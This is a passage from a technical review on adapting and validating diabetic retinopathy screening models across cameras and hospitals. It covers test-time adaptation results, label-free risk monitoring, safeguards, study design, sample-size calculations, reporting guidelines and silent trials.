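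| Images | Loss of Dice from source to target, frozen | Frozen Dice on target | Methods below frozen | Best Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundus photographs | 0.060 | 0.895 | 4 of 20 | 0.932 |
| Bowel tissue | 0.033 | 0.803 | 14 of 20 | 0.871 |
| Skin lesions | 0.075 | 0.853 | 11 of 20 | 0.926 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.046 | 0.909 | 2 of 20 | 0.966 |
| Liver CT | 0.235 | 0.660 | 0 of 20 | 0.850 |
| Thyroid ultrasound | 0.240 | 0.481 | 1 of 20 | 0.833 |
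| Brain MRI, mean of three tumour regions | 0.112 | 0.594 | 2 of 20 | 0.668 |

Adaptation lowered Dice in 34 of the 140 combinations. Harm was most common for bowel tissue, where the frozen model's performance had dropped the least, and rare for CT and ultrasound, where it had dropped the most. Chest X-rays don't fit this pattern, so a small initial drop in performance suggests a risk of harm but doesn't reliably predict it. In Yu and colleagues' table, five family averages are below the frozen model's for bowel tissue and skin lesions, although they write that all four families of methods beat the frozen model on average across image types.

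Adaptation can improve one measure while worsening another. On liver CT, TENT raised the Dice score, which measures overlap, from 0.660 to 0.692, but it also raised a measure of large boundary errors from 13.9 to 23.1.

SFDA-FSM, which changes the image's appearance, had the best Dice on fundus photographs, which the paper labels as OCT (a different technique). It also had the best score on ultrasound, 0.833, well above the 0.722 that the unadapted network achieved on its own source images. The target images may be easier once their appearance is corrected, but such a large gain needs independent replication. None of these results measures retinopathy grading.

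### Gains that depend on the type of corruption

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) shows more precisely when adaptation helps little. The experiment used CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with 15 artificial corruptions at five strengths and 10,000 images for each of the 75 combinations. It compared a frozen network with three adaptation methods: replacing the batch-normalisation statistics, TENT, and the paper's own version of EATA.

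| Corruption | Gain from new statistics | TENT | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.9 points | 28.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | 14.4 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| Digital | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Weather | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

The gain from adaptation varied by more than 20 percentage points between types of corruption, but by about two at most between methods. Each method did worse than the frozen network in six or seven conditions, which were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus where the frozen network was already at least 90% accurate. These losses were small. TENT, for example, lost 1.14 points at the mildest brightness setting but gained 39.9 points under the heaviest impulse noise.

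A retinal service should rely on the exact figures only with caution, but the general pattern is useful. If a new camera makes photographs only slightly brighter and the frozen model still grades them well, adaptation has little to correct.

Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over 256 consecutive batches on CIFAR-10. This result is reassuring only for streams of that length. It also doesn't cover a screening clinic's uneven mix of disease grades, because CIFAR-10's classes are equally common.

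They also show that a safeguard can almost stop a method from adapting the model. On average, EATA's accuracy differed by only 0.09 points from that of new statistics alone, probably because their version skips any image whose predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the average of earlier predictions. With ten classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, to an even average, so the filter would reject nearly every image once earlier predictions covered all the classes. With five retinal grades, the similarity would be 0.45. A team that copied this setting could wrongly conclude that EATA was safe for its patients, when EATA had barely trained the model.

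### Choosing settings without target labels

Developers normally choose a learning rate by testing several on labelled validation images, but test-time adaptation has no labelled target images, as *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) points out. Using the test labels instead inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 60%, and a developer tests each on 500 images. If the settings' errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about four percentage points more accurate than it is. Errors on the same images are correlated, so the real bias would be smaller, but it could still matter because many published gains are also small.

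Two common substitutes for labels are the entropy of the predictions and their consistency across augmented copies of an image. Both can give a useless model a good score, because a network that confidently calls every eye healthy has almost zero entropy and perfect consistency. Yu and colleagues add that these signals fluctuate with shift and noise, which makes performance unstable across centres.

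Sabarish and Parashar avoided target labels by choosing settings on source images, but a developer can't tell from those images which setting will work best under a shift. A better test is to treat a labelled source dataset as the new site, as described earlier. The developer should give that dataset a realistic mix of grades and a realistic patient order, and include the frozen model among the options.

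The choice of setting shouldn't depend only on the average gain. If one setting changes accuracy by +6, +5, +4 and −5 points on four held-out datasets, and another by +2, +2, +1 and 0, the first has the higher average. A screening service that can't tell which dataset its own site resembles may still prefer the second, because it doesn't lower accuracy on any of the four.

### Monitoring errors without labels

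A risk monitor tries to estimate whether the adapted model's errors have become unacceptable. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use the model's uncertainty, which is one minus its highest probability, as a substitute for the unknown errors. For plain grading errors, their lower bound is approximately

$$\text{error rate at the site}\;\ge\;\text{share flagged as uncertain}-\text{share flagged but correct on the source}$$

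If the monitor flags 35% of photographs at the site, and 8% of source photographs were flagged even though the model's prediction was correct, the estimated error rate is at least 27%. The monitor raises an alarm when this lower bound, after an allowance for chance, exceeds the source error rate plus a tolerance. With a source error rate of 15% and a tolerance of 5 points, the threshold is 20%, so 27% would trigger an alarm once the monitor had enough photographs. If the monitor's assumptions hold, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below a limit chosen in advance, however long it runs.

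The main assumption is that uncertainty still separates correct grades from wrong ones. If a new camera makes the model uncertain about eyes that it grades correctly, the monitor can raise a false alarm. If the model is confident in its errors, the bound stays low and no alarm sounds. Schirmer and colleagues partly address this by choosing a new uncertainty threshold after each update, but this requires labelled source photographs, which the hospital may not have permission to store.

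The monitor can also be slow because it tracks the average error since the start. Suppose the error rate is 15% for 100 batches and then doubles to 30%. The running average needs another 50 batches to reach 20%, and the allowance for chance adds further delay. The method also assumes that photographs arrive independently, which isn't true of photographs of the same patient's two eyes. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), which studies forecasting models rather than images, questions the premise of monitors that use the adapted model's own statistics.

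The same framework can monitor calibration through the Brier loss, which for a yes-or-no prediction is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Suppose a model is right for 80% of eyes and always 80% confident, and adaptation then raises its confidence to 99% without changing any decision. Accuracy stays at 80%, but the average Brier loss rises from 0.16 to 0.20.

### A safeguard procedure

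A hospital that still wants to adapt during use can limit the damage with the following procedure:

1. **Run the frozen model alongside.** Both models grade every photograph, and staff always compare the adapted model with the original, not with last week's version. This costs extra computing. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, criticise earlier tests for treating a parallel fallback model as free, which small devices may be unable to afford.
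2. **Set the limits before launch.** The team adapts the model to stored local photographs in several orders and with several batch sizes, and measures how much the grades normally vary.
3. **Check a fixed set of photographs after each update.** A growing share in one grade is a sign of collapse.
4. **Compare decisions patient by patient.** Suppose the frozen model refers 140 of 1,000 patients and the adapted one refers 135. The totals look almost the same, but the adapted model may have dropped 40 referrals and added 35. A person should grade those 75 patients.
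5. **Cap the change.** One way is to use 70% of the frozen model's probability and 30% of the adapted model's. With a threshold of 0.40, any eye to which the frozen model gives at least 0.58 then remains a referral, whatever the adapted model predicts.
6. **Reset when a limit is crossed.** The model returns to its source parameters, and adaptation stops until someone has found the cause.
7. **Fall back to a safe service.** If the frozen model has passed a local test, it can take over. Otherwise, human graders must.

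The cap also limits how much adaptation can help. If the frozen model gives a diseased eye a probability of 0.10, the combined probability can't exceed 0.37, so the patient still isn't referred. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises "blind anchoring" to a source model that may itself be failing, and weakens the link when the source model's predictions have high entropy. But the paper acknowledges that a source model can be confidently wrong, and then the link stays strong. A hospital whose frozen model fails badly on a new camera needs a better starting model more than a looser cap.

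Resetting too often is probably less dangerous than resetting too late. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, lowering the threshold for a reset improved long-term performance despite causing more false alarms. That study didn't test retinal grading, and a clinic would also have to consider patients whose grades change after a reset.

### Harms that the safeguards would miss

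Comparing the adapted model with the frozen one can't reveal an error that both make. If the frozen model confidently misses small haemorrhages and adaptation strengthens that mistake, the two models agree and no one reviews the eye. The comparison also can't show that local graders follow different rules.

Harm to a small group can be hard to detect from the number of disagreements alone. In 1,000 eyes with the EyePACS mix, about 20 have proliferative disease. If adaptation made the model miss half of them, only ten decisions would change, fewer than the 75 in the example above. A service that only counted disagreements would not find those ten eyes unless someone graded all the disputed ones.

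Testing on the fixed photographs can also miss harm. If they come from the source cameras, the adapted model may grade them perfectly while failing on photographs from the new one. With ungraded photographs from the new camera, a hospital can tell that the model changed but not whether it improved. It can find that out only by grading some of its own photographs, before launch and in regular audits afterwards.

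## Designing a validation study that can test the claim

Graded local photographs can show whether a model works at a hospital only if the people collecting them know which claim they are testing. The claim "Our model generalises to unseen sites" is not testable, because no result could contradict it. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model", and they call validation studies "evaluations" instead.

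### Wording the claim

A testable claim could read as follows:

> Version 2.1 of the model, with its preprocessing and a referral threshold of 0.40 fixed in advance, detects at least 85% of patients with referable retinopathy and flags at most 15% of those without it. This applies to adults with diabetes who attend routine screening at clinics that use a Canon CR-2 or a Nikon NF5050 camera.

Each part of this sentence rules out a way of making a poor result look good.

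| Part of the claim | What to fix before the study | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Parameters, preprocessing, number of views and the rule for combining them | The hospital installs something slightly different from what the study tested |
| Sites and cameras | The clinics and camera models, with a result for each | A good average hides one bad camera |
| Patients | Who is eligible, and what happens to those with ungradable photographs | The study leaves out the hardest eyes |
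| True grade | The graders, their protocol, and whether macular oedema counts | Part of the error is disagreement between graders |
| Threshold | Its value and the data that set it | The threshold suits the test patients and nobody else |
| Comparison | The frozen model, human graders or another product | The new method beats a weak opponent |

The system includes details that seem too small to mention, such as the order of the colour channels. Boumeshed and colleagues swapped the red and blue channels of the photographs just before their network graded them. On APTOS, the network's QWK was 0.700 with the swap, compared with 0.873 without it. On Messidor-2, the swap left a QWK of only 0.074, hardly better than chance, where the correct order had given 0.455. Software libraries store the channels in different orders, so someone installing the system could easily make this mistake.

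Hospitals can use the same name for a disease but grade it differently. In FOCUS, Restrepo and colleagues gave ten datasets a common set of yes-or-no labels, defining referable retinopathy as grade 2 or above, suspected macular oedema, or both. They warn that this does not make the original grading criteria equivalent. A study at several hospitals should therefore have one panel regrade a sample from each hospital.

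### Testing a model, a training method or an adaptation procedure

A hospital that buys a frozen model needs to know how that one set of parameters performs on its patients. A paper on a new training method makes a broader claim, because anyone who follows the method will get different parameters, which can perform very differently. Over Boumeshed and colleagues' four training runs, QWK hardly varied on APTOS (standard deviation 0.009), but on Messidor-2 it ranged from 0.327 to 0.455, and sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 16.0% to 35.0%. The run they used for their main results happened to be the best of the four on Messidor-2. A reader deciding whether to copy the training method therefore needs the results of all four runs.

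| Claim | What stays fixed | What the test has to vary |
|---|---|---|
| This model works at our clinics | Parameters, preprocessing, threshold | Patients |
| This training method produces better models for new sites | The training recipe | Sites and training runs |
| This adaptation procedure improves models at new sites | The update rule, its settings and the rule for resetting | Sites, patient orders and starting models |

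An adaptation procedure is a rule that turns a starting model and a stream of photographs into a series of changing models, so there is no single set of parameters to test. A study at one hospital shows the procedure's outcome only at that hospital, however many patients it includes. Running the same photographs in several orders shows how much the outcome depends on chance, but it does not add hospitals. If researchers test a procedure at eight sites in ten orders each, treating the 80 scores as independent could make the standard error of the average gain about three times too small.

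The study should use realistic patient orders. Complete shuffling mixes cameras and clinics in a way that doesn't happen in practice, so it may hide the harm that a run of similar patients can cause. A better test keeps each clinic session together and shuffles the sessions. The study should report results for the real order and the worst order, as well as the average across orders.

For online adaptation, each patient's result has to be the grade the model gave at the time. Regrading everyone with the final model would evaluate grades that were not used in patients' care. If a method updates the model on each batch before grading it, the study should do the same and report how long patients would have waited for the batch to fill.

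Offline adaptation is easier to evaluate because it produces a frozen model that researchers can test on a sample of local patients. That study would support using this version of the model at this hospital, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether the same adaptation procedure would help at another hospital.

### Keeping the data separate

A dataset may include photographs of both of a patient's eyes, taken over several years, so researchers should divide the training, tuning and test sets by patient rather than by photograph. Tang did this with BRSET and notes that the dataset's original benchmark did not. Splitting by patient is impossible with some datasets. APTOS, for example, has no patient identifiers, so researchers cannot check whether a patient's left eye is in the training set and their right eye is in the test set.

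Exact and near copies are easier to find. Boumeshed and colleagues shrank each photograph to a grey thumbnail of 96 by 96 pixels and subtracted a blurred version to remove broad differences in brightness. They then calculated the correlation between every pair of images from different partitions, including mirrored copies, and counted pairs with a correlation of 0.98 or more as duplicates. Of the 366 APTOS test images, 31 had a copy in the training or validation data. The training set contained 221 duplicate pairs, and the two copies had different grades in 52 of them.

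Removing the leaked images and two duplicates within the test set lowered QWK on APTOS only from 0.873 to 0.866, so leakage did not create the gap with Messidor-2. Leakage could matter more for a larger network that memorises its training images. The same check should cover every pair of public datasets in a study and the images used to pretrain the backbone, because a retinal encoder may have learned from the "unseen" photographs without their labels. This kind of search cannot find two different photographs of the same person.

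Developers should also choose settings on different source images from those that produce the source score. Otherwise the source score is too high, and so is the apparent loss at the new site. Tang describes choosing settings on Canon training and validation images, but for both of her retinopathy tasks, the classifier and input size she selected also had the highest score of all 20 combinations on the Canon test images. That could be a coincidence, but selecting on the test set would produce the same result. If she did select on the test set, some of the fall in staging QWK from 0.692 to 0.527 comes from a Canon score that was high by chance.

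Unlabelled images can also leak information from the test set. A method that adapts to 2,000 photographs and then grades the same 2,000 has fitted its statistics, memory or features to those patients. This is fair if the hospital wants to grade a stored backlog. If the claim concerns future patients, the study should adapt the model on photographs from, say, January to March, freeze it, and score it on different patients from April to June. An online method can use every photograph for both adaptation and testing, provided the model grades each patient's photographs before adapting to them.

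Scoring a model on the same local labels used to tune it can also overstate its performance. When Boumeshed and colleagues reset the cut-points between grades on Messidor-2, QWK was 0.598 when they fitted and scored the cut-points on the same images. It was 0.583 under cross-validation, which fits the cut-points on four-fifths of the images and scores them on the rest, in rotation. The difference is small because they fitted only four cut-points. Choosing among dozens of adaptation settings on the same labels could inflate the score more.

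### Giving the baseline the same information

A new method often receives information that the frozen model did not, so comparing the two measures the combined value of the extra information and the method. A matched baseline receives the same information and uses it in the simplest reasonable way.

| The new method also uses | Matched baseline |
|---|---|
| Several views of each eye | The frozen model, averaged over the same views |
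| Augmented copies of each photograph | The frozen model, averaged over the same copies |
| Unlabelled photographs from the site | The frozen model after simple colour matching on those photographs |
| The site's mix of grades | The frozen model with the prevalence correction |
| Some graded local photographs | The frozen model with its threshold reset on those photographs |
| A retinal encoder or larger images | Plain training with the same encoder and image size |

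The fifth row can be decisive. In Boumeshed and colleagues' experiment, sensitivity for referable disease on Messidor-2 was 35.0% with the original decision rule. Resetting one threshold with local labels raised sensitivity to 67.6% but lowered specificity from 96.6% to 77.7%. An adaptation method tuned on a few hundred local labels would have to improve on that trade-off, not on the original 35.0%.

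The baseline also has to be strong. Boumeshed and colleagues' plain network had an average QWK of 0.410 on 1,744 Messidor-2 images. They cite a study by Sheng and colleagues that trained on APTOS, tested on the same images and reached 0.642 with a network from the same EfficientNet-B0 family. That network added a high-resolution branch and a component for ordered grades, and Sheng and colleagues set its thresholds on APTOS. A method that raised the plain network's QWK by 0.15 would still leave it about 0.08 below Sheng and colleagues' result.

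### Scoring every patient

The main result should cover everyone who attended, with ungradable patients counted according to what the service would do with them. A second result for gradable patients alone can help to explain the first. A table should report both results for each camera. In BRSET, excluding inadequate photographs would make the Nikon's results look better than they are, because its share of them was more than twice the Canon's.

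A study that reports only AUC, sensitivity and specificity can miss badly wrong probabilities. The best threshold for Boumeshed and colleagues' referral probability was 0.187 on APTOS but 0.007 on Messidor-2, so the network gave tiny probabilities to many Messidor-2 eyes that needed referral, although it still ranked eyes better than chance. Collins and colleagues recommend plotting predicted against observed frequency, with a smooth curve fitted to individual patients' data. A simpler check is to compare the sum of the predicted probabilities with the number of referable patients that graders find. If the sum is 180 and graders find 120, the model overestimates the total by half. An adaptation study should make both checks on the same patients before and after adaptation.

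Results for subgroups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or other eye disease need confidence intervals, because the groups are often small. A claim that a model performs equally well across patient groups usually requires new data, because public data are limited. Restrepo and colleagues could compare ages and sexes in only three of their ten datasets: PAPILA, a glaucoma collection, and BRSET and mBRSET, both from Brazil. Only the two Brazilian datasets had usable records of image quality.

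### How many patients

The number of patients with the disease determines how precisely a study can measure sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is $p$ and the study should estimate it to within $d$ on either side with 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{3.84\times0.90\times0.10}{0.05^2}\approx139$$

for a sensitivity near 0.90 and a margin of 0.05. If 10% of screened patients have referable disease, the study needs about 1,390 patients. The 1,251 without referable disease would then fix a specificity near 0.90 to within 1.7 percentage points.

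A sample of 1,390 patients is slightly too small, because about half of all samples that size would contain fewer than 139 cases by chance. Recruiting 1,540 patients gives a 90% chance of reaching the target. The service could also keep recruiting until it has 139 cases.

These numbers are enough to estimate sensitivity, but not to show that it exceeds a minimum. If the true sensitivity is 90%, a study with 139 cases would have only about an even chance of supporting the claim of "at least 85%", because the lower end of the confidence interval would fall close to 85%. The table shows what some other aims require.

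| Aim | Cases needed | Patients to screen |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity near 90% for referable disease to within 5 points | 139 | 1,390 |
| Show that it exceeds 85%, with an 80% chance of success if it is really 90% | About 360 | 3,600 |
| Show that an adapted model (90%) detects more than the frozen one (85%), with an 80% chance of success | About 340 | 3,400 |
| Estimate a sensitivity near 90% for proliferative disease, present in 2% of patients, to within 5 points | 139 | 6,950 |

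The third row assumes that both models grade the same patients, and that 8% of all referable cases are found only by the adapted model and 3% only by the frozen model. If each model graded different patients, the study would need about 680 cases per model, or nearly 1,400 in all. Running both models on every photograph takes only extra computing time, so there is no good reason to use separate groups.

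A study of 1,390 patients would include about 28 with proliferative disease. If the model detected 25 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 72% to 98%. A subgroup making up a tenth of the patients would have only about 14 referable cases, so the estimate of the model's sensitivity in that subgroup would be uncertain by about 16 percentage points in each direction. A hospital that needs a precise estimate for a small subgroup would have to recruit more patients from it.

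Adding patients from a specialist clinic to reach the target faster would inflate the measured sensitivity, because these patients often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. The added cases would also distort the referral rate and calibration.

Grading only the patients the model flags saves even more work, but then nobody would find the cases it misses. In the 1,390-patient example, a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 250 people and passes 1,140, of whom 14 have referable disease. Graders could check a random 300 of the 1,140 and multiply the number of missed cases they find by 3.8. But they would find fewer than four on average, so the estimate of sensitivity would be far less precise than the formula suggests.

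The sample size in the formula is the number of independent patients, not photographs. Messidor-2 has two images per examination, and Boumeshed and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the images as independent, which may make their intervals slightly too narrow. If every patient contributed two referable eyes, and the model's errors in the two had a correlation of 0.5, the correct interval would be 22% wider than one that treated the eyes as independent. Using one referral decision per patient avoids the problem and matches how a clinic works.

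### How many sites

Enrolling more patients at one hospital makes the estimate for that hospital more precise but does not show how much hospitals differ. A model's sensitivity might, for example, average 90% across hospitals with a standard deviation of six percentage points between them. The unit of analysis for a claim about sites in general is therefore the site.

| Design | Referable cases in total | Margin of error for the average hospital |
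|---|---|---|
| One site, 140 cases | 140 | 12.8 points |
| Ten sites, 14 cases each | 140 | 6.2 points |
| Ten sites, 140 cases each | 1,400 | 4.0 points |

Spreading 140 cases over ten sites instead of one halves the margin of error without adding cases. A one-site study also has no data on the spread between hospitals, so it would probably report a margin of five points, and nothing in its results would show that this was too small for a claim about other sites. With only 14 cases per site, however, the ten-site design cannot be used to judge any single hospital. A service that needs results for individual hospitals as well as a claim about other sites has to fund the design in the last row.

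Real scores show how wide the spread can be. Zhang and colleagues give QWK separately for each of their six held-out datasets.

| | FGADR | APTOS | DDR | IDRiD | Messidor-2 | DeepDRiD | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.462 | 0.795 | 0.737 | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.740 | 0.710 |
| GDRNet, difference from plain | +0.063 | −0.036 | 0.000 | +0.035 | −0.011 | −0.023 | +0.005 |
| Lesion-prototype model, difference from plain | +0.089 | +0.051 | +0.040 | +0.040 | +0.066 | +0.015 | +0.050 |

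The mean for plain training is 0.71, but a hospital wants to know what it will get itself, as in effect the seventh dataset. A prediction interval gives a rough answer. If $\bar x$ is the mean over $K$ datasets and $s$ is the standard deviation between them, the interval is

$$\bar x\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1K}=0.710\pm2.571\times0.124\times1.080=0.710\pm0.344$$

where $t$ is the value from Student's distribution for five degrees of freedom. The next dataset could therefore have a QWK anywhere from about 0.37 to the ceiling of 1. For the lesion-prototype model, the interval starts at about 0.46. The paper's own figure of ±0.006 for plain training looks much more reassuring, but it describes how the six-dataset average changed when the researchers repeated the training. The spread between datasets is about 20 times as large.

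Comparing two methods on the same datasets removes much of this variation, because a hard dataset lowers both scores. The next table applies the same calculation to the differences between methods.

| Comparison | Mean gain in QWK | 95% interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for the next dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDRNet over plain training | 0.005 | −0.035 to 0.044 | −0.10 to 0.11 |
| VREx over plain training | 0.015 | −0.013 to 0.043 | −0.06 to 0.09 |
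| Lesion-prototype model over plain training | 0.050 | 0.024 to 0.077 | −0.02 to 0.12 |
| Lesion-prototype model over VREx | 0.036 | −0.004 to 0.075 | −0.07 to 0.14 |

The GDRNet result is compatible with either a useful gain or a loss of similar size, so it does not show that GDRNet is useless. The lesion-prototype model improves on plain training on average, and it did better on all six datasets. If each method were equally likely to win on each dataset, that would happen only once in 64 times. The next dataset could still show a small loss. The model's lead over VREx, the best of the rival methods, is less certain because the interval for the mean just includes zero.

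All of these intervals rest on strong assumptions. One is that the six datasets are a random sample of the places where the model might be used, but researchers use them because they are public. Another is that the scores are independent and roughly normal, but FGADR is a clear outlier. Plain training averages 0.76 on the other five datasets, with a prediction interval of 0.68 to 0.84. A developer who had tested on only those five would have been confident, yet the model scores 0.46 on FGADR. The spread also mixes real differences between sites with sampling error, especially on a small dataset such as IDRiD. QWK also depends on the mix of grades, so some of the spread may be unrelated to how well the model recognises disease.

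If the gains vary between sites as much as GDRNet's did, a study would need about 16 sites to estimate the average gain to within 0.02. If they are as consistent as the lesion-prototype model's, nine sites would be enough. Estimating plain training's average score to within 0.05 would take about 27 sites. Adding more sites would not make the next hospital's score much more predictable, because that uncertainty comes from real differences between hospitals. With a standard deviation of 0.124, the prediction interval extends at least about 0.24 on either side of the mean, however many sites are tested. Reducing the uncertainty further would require a test at the hospital itself.

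### What leave-one-domain-out tests can show

Leave-one-domain-out tests are a good way to compare training methods. Every method trains on the same source images and is tested on a dataset it did not train on. Reporting each target separately makes a failure such as the one on FGADR hard to miss. Zhang and colleagues also chose every checkpoint using source images, as a hospital without local labels would have to.

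But the test evaluates six different models, one for each dataset left out, and none of them is the model a developer would sell. A developer would probably train the finished product on all six datasets, which would leave no held-out dataset to test it. Any two of the six models also share four of their five training datasets, so a misleading shortcut in one shared dataset can affect several of the scores in the same way.

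Target labels can influence a method's design even if the model never trains on target images. Researchers have used the same few public datasets for years, and they tend to keep the components that score well on them. Ablation studies on the target datasets make this easier because they show which design works best there. A stronger test would use a dataset that the developers have never used, preferably one whose labels another group holds.

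A low score on a public dataset also does not show what caused it, and stored images cannot show whether clinic staff would retake a blurred photograph or ignore a referral. Boumeshed and colleagues are careful to describe their work as retrospective validation across datasets, not clinical validation.

A leave-one-domain-out test can include adaptation if researchers let each of the six models adapt to its target domain several times, with patients in a different order each time. This would be a reasonable early test of an adaptation procedure. But public datasets rarely preserve the order in which patients arrived, so researchers would have to guess the orders, and six target domains would still be a small sample.

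### What the reporting guidelines require

STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as a test of referral decisions against specialist grades. More than 240 people took part in developing it (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). It adds or changes 18 items compared with the 2015 version, and 14 of these are new according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that maps its methods to the list. TRIPOD+AI, which has 27 items, is for studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model, and it suits claims about probabilities or model updates.

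The table summarises their requirements on the points in this section. The STARD-AI column follows *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

| Subject | STARD-AI | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and images | Maker and model of each device; acquisition and preprocessing in enough detail to repeat | Preprocessing and quality checks, and whether they were similar across patient groups |
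| Threshold | The cut-off and the reason for it, with advance choices kept apart from exploratory ones | How the developers identified the threshold |
| Ungradable or missing results | How the study handled each | How the study handled missing data, and why it left any out |
| Sample size | The intended size and how the researchers determined it | Why the size was sufficient, separately for development and evaluation |
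| Fit to the new site | How outside data differ from the training data; whether the disease mix matches the intended patients | Differences between development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility and outcome |
| Differences between hospitals | Any analysis of variation in accuracy | Any analysis of variation between hospitals |
| Subgroups | Any assessment of bias and fairness | Performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups |
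| Model updates | No separate item | Any update, the updated model and its performance |

The third guideline, CLAIM, covers AI in medical imaging more generally. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it encourages detailed reporting of the dataset, preprocessing, annotation, data partitions, network, training and performance. The 2024 revision, *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues, 2024), adds an item for reporting the image acquisition protocol. With that information, readers of several papers in this field could have separated a camera effect from a patient effect.

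The guidelines cover reporting, not study design. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality, and refer readers to PROBAST+AI for that. A study at one hospital could comply with TRIPOD+AI without measuring variation between hospitals, because those results need to be reported only "if examined". Collins and colleagues refer researchers with several hospitals or datasets to an additional checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster.

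The reporting guidelines fit online adaptation poorly. The TRIPOD+AI items on updating suit a single recalibration, which leaves one updated model to describe, but a model that changes with every batch has hundreds of versions. A report on such a model should also give the update rule and its settings, the batch size, the data orders tested, the number of resets, and the frozen model's results on the same patients. STARD-AI does include an item on whether the researchers stored the system's outputs and can make them available for audit. Those outputs may be the only way to check an online method's published score.

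A paper's statement that it followed a reporting guideline is weak evidence that it did. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review of 118 papers that referred to the CLAIM checklist. Only 12 supplied a completed checklist, while 70 just mentioned following it. When the reviewers checked claims about individual items, an average of 81% were valid. Someone judging a validation study should therefore look in the paper itself for the cameras, the threshold, the ungradable patients and the results for each site.

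## Approving the system at a site and monitoring it in use

After a validation study shows that a model is accurate enough for a clinic, the clinic still has to install it, connect it to cameras and referral records, and train its staff. Mistakes at any of these steps can make an accurate model perform poorly in use. The safest way to find them is to run the model for a while before anyone relies on it.

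### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the model grades every patient's photographs in the working system, but the staff treating them don't see its results. The existing service still makes every referral decision. Specialists grade the same patients without seeing the model's results, and the team compares the two sets of grades.

The first check needs no patients. The manufacturer supplies photographs with their expected outputs, and the clinic runs the photographs through the installed system and compares the results. Any difference beyond rounding suggests a fault, such as the swapped colour channels that harmed the performance of Boumeshed and colleagues' network.

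The trial then measures things that stored images can't show, such as how many photographs never reach the server, how long results take, and how many patients the model would refer each week. It can also serve as the local validation study if specialists grade every patient's photographs. A clinic with 100 patients a week would need about 14 weeks to reach the 1,390 patients in the earlier sample-size example.

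The team needs a rule for patients whom the model flags but the service doesn't refer. If the model has found proliferative disease that a grader missed, the patient could lose their sight while waiting for the trial to end. An independent specialist can review these disagreements every week. The team stores both original grades before each review so that it doesn't alter the comparison.

A silent trial can't show what staff will do once they see the results. The clinic can therefore begin real use under supervision, as in Raumviboonsuk and colleagues' Thai study, where specialists checked every image.

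### Setting the threshold and the acceptance criteria

The trial's data also help the clinic choose a referral threshold. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have referable retinopathy.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients referred | Referable patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 95% | 80% | 275 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 90% | 90% | 180 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 84% | 94% | 138 | 16 |

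Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30 finds five more patients with disease but leads to 95 more referrals, or 19 for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how soon the clinic will photograph the missed patients again and how many appointments the hospital has. Clinicians should decide this, and the team should then check the chosen threshold on different patients. If the manufacturer has fixed the threshold as part of the approved product, the clinic can only accept or reject it.

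The team should write down its acceptance criteria before it looks at any results, including what will happen if the system fails one of them:

| Criterion | Example of a limit | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Outputs match the manufacturer's on every reference photograph | Repair the installation and repeat the test |
| Referable disease | Sensitivity of at least 85% in at least 139 cases | Do not launch |
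| Proliferative disease | A specialist reviews every missed case | Do not launch if the misses have a common cause |
| Ungradable patients | No more than 10% on any camera | Service the camera or retrain its operators |
| Workload | No more than 200 referrals per 1,000 patients | Add appointments or reconsider the threshold |

The minimum number of cases matters as much as the required sensitivity. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% has about a 26% chance of scoring 85% or better on 30 referable cases, but only about a 6% chance on 139.

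### Camera operators and ungradable photographs

The US regulation for retinal diagnostic software, 21 CFR 886.1100, requires manufacturers to provide a training programme on taking good images and to test its effect on users. A clinic should also check for itself whether the training worked, since badly placed fields accounted for most of the difference in quality between the Canon and Nikon photographs in BRSET. Each operator could photograph 20 patients under supervision before working alone. Operators need to practise centring each field, cleaning the lens, labelling each image with the correct eye and recognising when to retake a picture.

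The clinic also needs a way to refer patients whose photographs remain ungradable. Suppose 120 of 1,000 patients have no gradable photograph at the first attempt, and retakes during the visit produce one for 80 of them. The other 40 need a specialist appointment, and someone has to check that they get one. The software must never record a missing result as a negative one, whether the cause was a cataract or a failed network connection.

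### Is an adapted model still the approved device?

If a manufacturer sells the same model to 20 clinics and each copy adapts to local photographs, a month later the clinics will be using 20 different models that the regulator has not reviewed.

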